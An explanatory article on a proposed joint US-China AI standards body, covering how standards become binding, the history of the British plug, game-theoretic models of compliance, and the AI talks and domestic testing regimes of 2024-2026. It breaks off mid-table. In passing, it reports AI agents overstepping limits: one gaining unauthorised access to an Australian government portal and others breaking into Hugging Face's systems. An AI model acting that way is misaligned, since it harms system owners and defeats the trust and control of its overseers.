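# A Joint US-China AI Standards Body, and Whether Shared AI Standards Can Be Enforced Globally

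## What a technical standard is and how it becomes binding

A joint US-China AI standards body is a proposed institution through which the United States and China would write AI safety standards together, either on their own or within a wider international organisation. The proposals mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A small number of companies, nearly all in these two countries, build these models. As of late 2026, no such body exists. The main doubt about the idea is whether anything would make companies obey the standards, especially a company whose own government has little wish to enforce them. This doubt is an old one and applies equally to standards for other products, such as fire hoses.

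A technical standard is a published document that sets requirements, test methods or definitions. The usual formal definition comes from a guide by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which together publish most of the world's international product standards. Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, repeats the guide's definition of a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Organisations that draft and approve such documents are called standards bodies.

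That definition does not oblige anyone to comply, and the ISO/IEC guide allows standards to be voluntary or mandatory. The WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, by contrast, defines a "standard" as a document with which compliance is not mandatory, and a "technical regulation" as a document on product characteristics or production methods with which compliance is mandatory. The two may have identical wording. They differ in whether a government has decided to require compliance. The agreement also defines conformity assessment as any procedure for determining whether a product meets the requirements in either kind of document, such as sampling, testing, inspection or certification.

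People who call for "AI standards" can have very different documents in mind. ISO (1976) allowed a technical specification to contain terminology, test methods, levels of safety or a code of practice, and people debating AI standards mix up much the same things. A terminology standard might define an AI incident, or recursive self-improvement (AI systems developing the next generation of AI systems with little human involvement). A test method specifies how to measure something, such as how many attempts a model gets at a hacking task and whether its safeguards are on, but not what score is acceptable. Management-process standards specify who must review a model before release and what records to keep, but a company could fully comply with one and still release a dangerous model. Only a safety threshold attaches a consequence to a result, such as a capability level above which a developer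 may not release the model at all.

These kinds of standard differ greatly in how much a government gives up by agreeing to them. It gives up almost nothing by agreeing on vocabulary, while a threshold could keep the country's leading company from selling its best product. An announcement that two powers have "agreed on AI standards" therefore means little until we know which kind. There is some early evidence that a standard's content affects whether countries adopt it. *Both eyes open* (2023) reports research by von Ingersleben-Seip which found that countries had so far adopted only technical standards for AI, and had failed to agree on ethical ones because their values differed too much. That finding is several years old, and ethical standards are not the same as safety thresholds, but it does show that a standard can fail because countries never agree on it, before any of them has a chance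 to cheat.

### From a committee to the border: the British plug

A technical standard goes from draft to enforcement in four steps. Someone drafts and approves it, it gains legal force, someone checks whether products or firms comply, and those that don't face consequences. The standard for the British three-pin plug, BS 1363, has been through all four steps.

Work on the British plug standard, BS 1363, began in June 1942, when a committee of the Institution of Electrical Engineers started planning the wiring of post-war housing. *The origin of the BS 1363 plug and socket-outlet system* (Wiring Matters, 2006), by Malcolm Mullins, who worked for the plug maker MK Electric, recounts that the committee met 22 times. A majority at first wanted a 10-amp socket and a plug with round pins, but the members later agreed unanimously on 13 amps and a fuse in every plug. In their report, they argued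 that a single standard mattered enough that individual preferences, and even minor technical considerations, should give way to whatever was likeliest to win general acceptance. In December 1946 the Minister of Supply told Parliament that manufacturers were developing the plug while they waited for the British Standards Institution (BSI) to issue the specification, and that retooling would delay substantial supplies for about a year (Hansard, 1946), and the system was introduced in 1947.

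A BSI committee now maintains the standard. BSI's *PEL/23*, the committee's web page, lists the stages as proposal, drafting, public comment, comment resolution, approval and publication. It dates the proposals to revise BS 1363 to January 2020, and BSI's *Get plugged in to the changes to the BS 1363 standard series* lists the resulting editions as 2023. Three years is acceptable for a plug standard, but it would be a long time for a standard on frontier AI, where developers replace their models within months.

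*Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) explains that a standard becomes legally binding only when it becomes the technical basis for a law or regulation, though there are other sources of pressure to comply. Large buyers, including government agencies, may refuse to order goods that do not meet the standard. A contract that names the standard binds only that supplier, while a procurement rule applies to every firm that wants to sell to the government. Insurers can have a similar effect if they refuse to cover products that do not comply.

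*The Plugs and Sockets etc. (Safety) Regulations 1994* give the plug standard, BS 1363, its legal force. They require every type of standard plug to be approved as conforming to BS 1363 by a "notified body" (an organisation officially authorised to assess products). Manufacturers, importers, shops and landlords who let furnished rooms must supply only compliant goods.

The law cites the 1984 edition of the standard, as the Health and Safety Executive's note *The Plugs and Sockets etc (Safety) Regulations 1994* shows, so it doesn't change when BSI publishes a new edition. However, a clause accepts other specifications with an equivalent level of safety, and officials took these to include later British Standards. Any law that cites an AI standard will face the same problem in a worse form. If the law names a dated edition, that edition will become outdated, but if it names whatever edition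 is current, a committee of engineers can change the law by revising the standard.

The next step is conformity assessment. A notified body examines the design and inspects or tests samples, rather than every plug, to judge whether the manufacturer can keep making plugs that meet the standard. An approval can last up to seven years, and the manufacturer must report any change to the design during that time. This duty matters little for plugs, which hardly change, but it would be the most important requirement for AI models, which developers update all the time.

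Local trading standards officers enforce the regulations. The official guidance, the Department of Trade & Industry's *Electrical Equipment* (2007), explains that when a fault is unrelated to safety, officers must first issue a notice and give the supplier time to fix it, but they can act immediately on dangerous goods. The maximum penalty was then six months in prison, a £5,000 fine, or both. Often the authorities act against the product itself. In August 2026 they rejected a shipment of floor fans at the British border because the live pin on the plug was shorter than BS 1363 allows (*Product Safety Report*, 2026). British officials had no authority over the manufacturer in Dongguan, in southern China, but they could enforce the standard because they controlled the border. They were applying a market access condition, a rule that a product may be sold in a territory only if it meets stated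 requirements. Such conditions work well for imported physical goods, but much less well for an AI model that a company runs inside its own country and never offers for sale abroad.

### Why some standards enforce themselves

The government introduced the 1994 regulations largely because many counterfeit and unsafe plugs were reaching the British market, even though BS 1363 had been in use for over forty years. The standard specifies the plug's shape, so that it fits the socket, and sets safety requirements, such as those for the fuse. Counterfeiters have every reason to get the shape right, because buyers won't keep a plug that doesn't fit, but buyers can't see whether the fuse works. One *Product Recall* notice concerns three-pin plugs that installers had attached to ovens and hobs in new houses. The plugs evidently fitted the sockets, but a fuse fault could make them overheat, melt and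 catch fire.

A compatibility standard makes products work together, and market pressure does most of the enforcing. Büthe and Mattli give the example of freight containers. Once the dimensions were common, cranes, ships, railway wagons and lorries could all handle the same box, and a firm with odd-sized boxes would shut itself out. They also recall the great fire of Baltimore in the early twentieth century, when fire companies came from as far as New York but largely stood idle because their hoses did not fit the city's hydrants. The towns had never agreed on a common fitting, although none of them gained by being different.

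Self-enforcement keeps a common standard in place once one exists, but it keeps incompatible local standards in place just as firmly. Plugs still differ from country to country, although a single design would help trade, because switching would require hundreds of millions of adapters and, in many countries, the eventual replacement of every socket. BSI's *13A plugs, socket-outlets, adaptors and connection units solution pack* claims that around 50 overseas markets have adopted the British specifications, but the others have little reason to follow.

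Safety standards involve different incentives. *International "Standards" and International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) uses game theory to distinguish two kinds of standards. Some solve a coordination problem, where each user gains when others use the same thing. Others deal with a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does. The table below shows two developers, A and B, who decide separately whether to comply. The numbers are invented. Higher is better, and only the order matters.

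| What the two developers do | Compatibility standard (A, B) | Safety standard (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A complies, B does not | 0, 1 | 0, 5 |
| B complies, A does not | 1, 0 | 5, 0 |
| Neither complies | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the middle column, a developer that abandons the common standard while the other keeps it drops from 3 to 1 because it loses its partner and gains nothing, so no inspector is necessary. In the right-hand column, the same move raises its payoff from 3 to 5, because it saves the cost of testing and ships its product sooner while its rival waits. If the rival is already cheating, a developer that complies gets 0 instead of 1. Each developer therefore does better by cheating whatever the other does, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3.

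Enforcement changes these payoffs. Suppose inspectors catch a violator with probability *q* and the penalty subtracts *F* points. Cheating on a compliant rival then yields 5 − *qF*, which is worse than complying once *qF* exceeds 2. A penalty of 3 is enough if detection is certain, but the penalty must exceed 20 if inspectors catch only one violation in ten. Harsh punishment can in principle offset weak checking, but only as far as someone can impose it, and no one can impose much on the United States or China. Penalties are easier to impose within a country. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) compares two American schemes of industry self-regulation and notes that INPO, the nuclear operators' body, generally has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care. It suggests that this is because a government regulator monitors INPO's programme and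 can back it with sanctions.

The right-hand column's fit to AI is debatable. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats races for capability as a Prisoner's Dilemma but the adoption of safe practices as a Stag Hunt, a game in which each side prefers to comply if the other does. The Stag Hunt matches the middle column, where players need reassurance more than punishment. The study also used a language model to match 604 AI risks to six standard games. Each risk fitted about three games on average, partly because the instructions were deliberately inclusive, but the overlap is still a reason not to base a case for or against a treaty on one table.

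The two sides may also prefer racing to mutual compliance. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a model in which two players who both act unsafely get a payoff of 2 each per round, while two who both act safely get only 1. There is a dilemma only once the accumulated risk of disaster is counted. Over the whole race, two safe players can expect 59 each and two unsafe players 68 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that an unsafe player loses everything. Safety is therefore better only if *p* is above 9/68, or about 13 per cent. That threshold follows from payoffs chosen for the experiment, so it does not apply to the real world, but the choice between racing and complying still depends on *p*. A government that puts the chance of disaster at 2 per cent and one that puts it at 30 per cent may disagree about whether mutual compliance with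 the same draft standard is worth having, and better inspection will not settle that disagreement.

When both sides want the agreement to hold, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points to how much the first side to break it would improve its chance of winning the race and how much the agreement lowers the probability of catastrophe. In the table's terms, designers of an agreement can try to lower the 5 or raise the 3.

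### What "enforced globally" can mean

"Enforced globally" has at least three meanings, and arguments about AI standards often confuse them. It may mean that every state writes the rule into its own law. The British plug standard is far from that, and people can still disobey a law, as the fans at the border showed. It may mean that every frontier developer complies. Since there are few such developers, laws in two or three countries might be enough, and commercial pressure might produce some compliance without any law, as it did for containers. Or it may mean that someone detects and penalises violators wherever they are, even if many violations still occur. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets anti-money-laundering standards and publicly lists countries that fall short, does something like this to states.

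A US-China agreement that bound all the leading companies would fail the first test but, for now, pass the second. Whether that is good enough depends on the danger. If the harm grows with the number of violators, high but incomplete compliance prevents most of it. But if a single reckless developer could cause a catastrophe, one developer outside the agreement, such as a new entrant in a third country, could defeat its purpose.

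Four questions therefore apply to any scheme for AI standards: who writes the standard, what gives it legal force, who checks compliance, and what happens to those who do not comply. For the plug, one state has authority over the last three. No government has that authority over both the United States and China.

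## What Washington and Beijing have agreed in their AI talks, 2024 to 2026

The American and Chinese governments first met for official talks on AI in 2024. By late November 2026, both had confirmed in writing that they would hold a dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. American officials have also described two agreements that are more ambitious, one on military decisions and one on "joint guardrails", but only in spoken remarks. The talks have not produced a technical standard, although the Americans expect the talks to cover how each country tests its models.

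### Geneva and the nuclear statement

According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), the two governments recognised in November 2023 that they needed formal talks on AI. Their representatives met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both sides called the meeting "constructive", according to China Daily, but it produced no joint document.

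Four participants cited in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) remember the talks less warmly. They said that the Americans arrived with high hopes and that the Chinese side dismissed their worries about runaway AI as academic. The delegations seem to have come for different reasons. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, say that Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted into politics and trade. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that China treated the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had earlier treated climate talks, and that several Chinese technology agencies took part in a supporting role. If so,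 the problem was less a shortage of Chinese experts than the fact that political officials were in charge.

The two governments later agreed to arrange a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, but the talks lapsed. The main result came instead from Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, who both affirmed in November 2024 the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MacCarthy and Schonander point out that this was not a formal agreement. Neither leader made his own restraint depend on the other's, and the only things to negotiate were the timing and setting of the announcement. Nobody checks compliance, and there is no penalty for breaking the promise. That may not matter much here, because each government had its own reasons for keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. A limit on commercial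 AI models would be harder, since a government could want its rival to observe the limit but prefer not to observe it itself.

### The Beijing summit, May 2026

In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in software, and that it would not release the model publicly. The model prompted the US and Chinese governments to return to talks on AI. Laurie Chen of Reuters reported in May that White House officials accepted that systems like Mythos made a channel of communication with China essential. China had suggested a dialogue led by the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and a Chinese vice finance minister, Liao Min. Expectations were low, partly because neither ministry specialises in AI.

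Donald Trump and Xi then met in Beijing in mid-May. Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said only that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI. Xinhua's report of his remarks, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), contains nothing about a protocol or non-state actors. Later in the year, an American official again described something specific, and the Chinese government again confirmed only that the two sides would talk.

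### The September texts

The two countries' trade negotiators met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September 2026. China's commerce ministry said that they agreed to create an AI dialogue within their existing trade consultations, under Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, and held its first session. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* summarises the ministry's statement. Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September, and each government then published its own account of what they had agreed. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American account, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

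| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The substance is the same, but the name of the technology differs. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred name for artificial intelligence in general. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use it, and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" and that all parties could discuss the question and seek consensus, which implies that they had not reached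 one.

People who write standards need a single name for each thing, even where diplomats can accept two. AI researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems that surpass humans, so an "SI incident" might mean any serious failure of an AI system, or only a failure of a system more capable than any person. A drafting committee would have to choose between these meanings before writing anything else. It would also have to define "incident", which neither government did in its September text.

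Bessent and He, as trade negotiators, have authority and meet often, unlike the officials in Geneva. But they also bargain over tariffs, so either side could hold back cooperation on AI safety to get something else it wants. MacCarthy and Schonander had argued in July that the AI talks should stay separate from the dispute over American chip exports, which is harder when the same two people lead the trade talks.

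Neither president presented the September agreement as a step towards regulation. Before the summit Trump said he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Xi called instead for AI to always remain under human control.

### The incident channel

The channel is meant to stop an AI accident from turning into a security crisis. In June 2026 an agent built by OpenAI gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would have had to decide whether an American company had lost control of its software or the American government was attacking them. A quick message from Washington could help, but only if OpenAI had already told Washington what happened. Beijing would also have to believe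 the message, even though a government that had ordered the attack would have reason to send the same one.

The channel was not yet working in mid-November. The two sides were still relying largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to Reuters' sources cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). At about the same time, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

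A modest technical standard could fill these gaps. It would define a reportable incident, set a deadline for reporting it, and list what the report must contain, such as the model involved and whether the developer has shut it down. Neither country would have to give up a capability to agree to this. But each would need a domestic rule requiring its companies to report incidents to the government, so that officials could pass on the warning.

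### Exchanging test methods

In a speech on relations with China in New York on 10 November, nine days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, Bessent said the dialogue would guard against shared risks. He said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Of everything the two governments have discussed, such an exchange comes closest to the work of a standards body, because technical standards can specify test methods.

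A shared standard is still some way off. When two countries exchange practices, each learns how the other tests, but both can go on testing differently. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of breaking into a protected network on any one attempt, and that the attempts are independent. A country whose testers allow one attempt will report a 10 per cent risk. A country whose testers allow ten will report a 65 per cent risk that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Both would be reporting honestly on the same model. After an exchange, the two governments would understand why their figures differ, but they would need a common test method to make the figures comparable. They would also need to agree on whether a 65 per cent risk is too high to release the model.

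Most of what makes a standard binding is also missing. Bessent did not mention a joint group to draft or approve a method, or a law requiring companies to use it. Each country would presumably test its own models and choose what to report. Chinese testers are unlikely to get access to the most capable American models. Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos, and the industry analyst Paul Triolo calls such access "politically radioactive" in Washington. It is also unclear how firmly China has committed to the exchange. Bessent spoke of what he expected, while the Chinese text from September mentions only an exchange of views on risks and benefits.

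### Shenzhen: what was said and what was written

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. VOA found no mention of this agreement in any written statement released after the talks. In Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi made a much more general proposal to Trump, that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

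The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent describing the agreement in two different ways in the same interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. If a general ordered an attack and a swarm of drones then chose its own targets, the second version would allow this because a human launched the operation, while the first would probably forbid it. Without a written text to settle which version applies, neither government can show that the other has broken the agreement.

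The leaders did issue a written declaration that day, but it concerned nuclear weapons. China, Russia and the United States promised to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

Trump made his own announcement at the White House on 20 November, saying of himself and Xi, "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, says he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, published a weaker version, in which Trump said the countries could work together on safeguards.

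At the APEC summit that same week, Trump had said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* also reports his promise not to let such regulation happen and his admission that the technology has "some bad elements" that need careful handling. The two positions are compatible if Trump objects only to "globalist" rules, such as those from the United Nations or another body with wide membership, and would accept rules that he and Xi make between themselves. But he also opposed "anything to control" AI, which seems to rule out even guardrails agreed with Xi.

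If Trump means a deal between two leaders, he and Beijing may disagree about who should write the rules. In September Guo called the bilateral dialogue an "important pathway" but said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The two presidents were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

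### How far the talks should go

MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to be very limited, at least at first. Specialists from each government would meet regularly to explain how they test for and reduce a short list of dangers, including AI help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and AI errors that could wreck critical infrastructure. Neither government would adopt safety measures in exchange for the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander call this approach "parallel", a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, and their model is the nuclear statement of 2024. They reject the view of Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, that the talks should aim for agreements that constrain both countries' AI development. They also think Triolo's proposal for a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines is too ambitious.

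Their plan involves no promises, so nobody can cheat on it. It would work well for measures that a country wants regardless of what its rival does, such as securing its own power grid. But it does nothing about measures that a government will take only if its rival does too, which may include some of the most important ones. "We can't pause," Bessent said on 8 September, because "the Chinese won't pause." A government that reasons like this needs a promise from the other side and a way to check that it is kept.

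Exchanging information could still change what each government wants. As in the race game described earlier, that depends heavily on how likely each thinks disaster is, and evidence might bring their estimates closer. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that honestly showing China what Americans observed in that attack, and what they are doing about it, would be "a huge way to influence China".

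Toner's remark appears in a report by a Washington think tank that wants the talks to go much further, Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its authors wrote before the September talks and wanted the two governments to start discussing how to slow the development of frontier AI. They proposed five results:

1. an emergency line for urgent safety concerns;
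2. a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI, serious enough to justify slowing development;
3. a working group, with a date for its first meeting, on how each side uses testing and restrictions;
4. a joint declaration that research on alignment and control (making models do what people intend and keeping them in check) should be public;
5. a joint statement by the two presidents about the risk of losing control.

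The September summit produced the first of these in principle and set a date for more talks, but it did not create a working group on slowing development. The hardest item is the definition of a "genuine security threat", a phrase from a post by China's state television, which wanted the Americans to separate such threats from ordinary technological competition. One capability can be both. A model that finds unknown flaws in software endangers every country's infrastructure and also gives its owner an advantage in espionage. Each government will be tempted to call a capability a threat when its rival is ahead and competition when it is ahead itself. The Center for American Progress concedes that either side can always find a reason to reject a definition, and suggests starting with a narrow one.

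State television's other condition was that any rules must also bind American companies, and it asked for third-party audits of those companies. The Center for American Progress replies that the United States has mostly met this condition already, since state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. But in the same report, the Center criticizes the federal government for keeping its arrangement for vetting new models secret, and that secrecy means Beijing cannot know what the arrangement requires of American companies.

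The fourth proposal is the most promising because it does not depend on trust. Even if only the Americans published their safety research, Chinese developers could build it into the models they release to the public, which would make the United States safer. Like a compatibility standard, the proposal would therefore need little enforcement. The paper's claim that safety techniques give nobody a lasting competitive advantage seems too optimistic, though. Customers will pay more for a model that reliably does what they ask, so companies may well keep the methods for building one to themselves.

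The two governments could agree on shared terms for risks and on levels of response, instead of fixed red lines. A red line forbids something in advance, such as releasing a model that can do a particular kind of damage. Response levels would set out what governments should do as a danger grows. The lowest level might require only a message to the other side, and the highest might require the developer to shut the model down. This scheme would require less at the start, and it could outlast any particular generation of models. But someone has to decide which level an incident has reached, and the country whose company caused it will usually argue for a lower one, so the levels would need to be based on common tests.

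Some Chinese experts favour starting small. One scholar, summarised in the newsletter AI Safety in China, calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommends exchanges on safety evaluation, work on common terms and joint exercises in responding to an AI emergency. A proposal from Tsinghua CISS, a security centre at Tsinghua University, would begin with misuse by non-state actors, which Bessent also emphasised in May. This is probably the easiest issue to agree on, because neither government wants terrorists to have a model that helps them make a biological weapon.

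Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, focuses more on the process for reaching agreement than on what the two sides should agree on first. Bishop drafted his plan with an AI model, Astra, and doubts that the politics will allow it. Under the plan, Bessent and He would lead a permanent dialogue that met four times a year, preferably in Switzerland, and working groups would continue between meetings. Technical specialists would study particular risks, senior officials would turn their findings into recommendations, and the principals would approve decisions. Companies could advise governments but not negotiate for them.

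This is the closest of these plans to a joint standards body. Bishop wants the dialogue to develop "shared terminology and measurement" and eventually to offer its successful norms to other countries. He includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American government's measurement and standards agency, among the participants. The plan's main weakness is its breadth. Bishop lists 17 American participants besides the Treasury and 15 Chinese ones, and his agenda runs from nuclear command to unemployment. A group that size could easily spend its first year deciding what to discuss, although he suggests a small core that other agencies would join only when they have something to contribute. Even if the working groups wrote an excellent testing standard, American and Chinese companies would not have to follow it unless their own governments wrote it into law or made it a condition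 of doing business.

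## How the United States and China write and apply their own AI standards

The United States and China would each apply a joint AI standard to companies through its own national system. American officials write detailed guidance on testing AI models, but no federal law requires developers to follow it. China's regulators can keep a chatbot off the market, but they wrote their testing rules mainly to control what chatbots tell the public.

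### The American system

Private organisations write most American technical standards. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit, accredits these organisations, approves their documents as American National Standards and represents the country at ISO. The government takes part through NIST, its standards agency, which does research and publishes guidance such as the AI Risk Management Framework of 2023. NIST describes the American approach as "private sector-led", and its own guidance is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, for example, introduces a draft guide to testing that developers are free to ignore.

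A small office inside NIST tests the most capable models. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most writing about it uses the older abbreviation. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks, which include helping industry write voluntary standards and testing models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

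CAISI needs developers' consent to test their models. It signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024, as NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. In 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the new agreements cover tests before and after release.

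Sources disagree about CAISI's budget. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin, researchers writing in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, give $15 million, or about a sixth of the British budget. The lower figure has better support, because FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* gives it for fiscal 2026 and reports the same amount for each of the two years before. A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously would write the office into law and give it $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the office needs closer to $100 million.

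More money alone would not give CAISI authority. Nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to it, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out. In 2026 the Commerce Department, which contains CAISI, used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI had apparently run tests only days earlier, but Transformer reports that they had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among people close to Trump. So the federal government can block a model, but officials decide case by case, and a developer cannot know in advance what result would satisfy them.

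The White House has also restricted what CAISI tells the public. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up what PPC Land describes as a voluntary review of the most capable models before release. Days later, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June, so the halt was not total. But in November the Associated Press still described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research, and the office had no permanent director.

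On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company promises four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor its models for dangers in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
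- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board.

The accord contains no common test method and no government-appointed auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, in effect acting as their own standards body. On 3 December the White House announced that the companies are to hire their auditors by the end of December and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance. Lee and Hedlin add in Delo that the accord does not require companies to notify regulators of safety problems, which matters for the incident channel with Beijing.

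The duties that courts can enforce come from state laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million. New York has passed a similar law, and an audit requirement in Illinois will take effect in 2028.

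California's law makes each company's own promises binding instead of setting a test or a pass mark, so a cautious company takes on stricter duties than a careless one. The law also requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks. If the United States and China published a joint testing standard, the largest American developers would probably have to explain whether and how they used it, even if Congress never acted.

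### The Chinese system

In China the government directs the whole process. The Standardization Administration of China oversees national standards, some mandatory and others only recommended. TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, drafts many of the standards on AI safety. Sheehan (2026) explains in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that experts from industry, universities and government write these standards, and that regulators combine them with mandatory registration and testing of models.

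China's registration requirement puts pressure on companies to follow even a recommended standard. Under rules from 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before it offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion. TC260's main standard for such services, GB/T 45654 of 2025, is only recommended, but officials use it to judge applications, so a company that ignored it would struggle to launch. This is a condition of market access, like the one for British plugs. An important gap is that the 2023 rules exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China, including those it uses only in its own laboratories.

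The standard lists 31 risks. The first group covers breaches of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, and the rest deal mostly with discrimination, unfair business practices and individual rights. The list reflects the history of China's AI regulation. Sheehan writes that the early rules aimed to stop AI from disrupting existing controls on information, and that regulators later applied the same tools to labels for AI-generated content, companion chatbots and AI agents. He also argues that these rules did not dramatically slow Chinese innovation, which is some evidence against White House adviser David Sacks's warning that overzealous testing could slow deployment.

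TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, now in version 3.0, covers a broader range of dangers. The first version, published in 2024, already warned that AI could help non-experts produce nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. However, the framework is guidance, and a company does not lose its registration merely by ignoring it.

The CAC also shares authority over AI with the industry ministry, the science ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state's economic planning agency) and others. Lee and Hedlin write in Delo that some of these agencies lack the technical skill to assess the most advanced models. Many of the best experts work in private institutes, which cannot make a company hand over its newest model or its internal logs.

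The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which China presents as its counterpart to CAISI, is a network of existing institutions launched in February 2025, with its address at Tsinghua University. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, found that it existed mainly to represent China in international discussions and advise the government, and that it neither tested models itself nor imposed requirements on developers. Some members, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, do run tests, but Singer and colleagues could not always establish how good those tests were.

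### A test for help with biological weapons

Suppose the two governments agreed that developers must test every frontier model before release for whether it helps people make biological weapons. The table shows how that requirement would fare under each country's current arrangements.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
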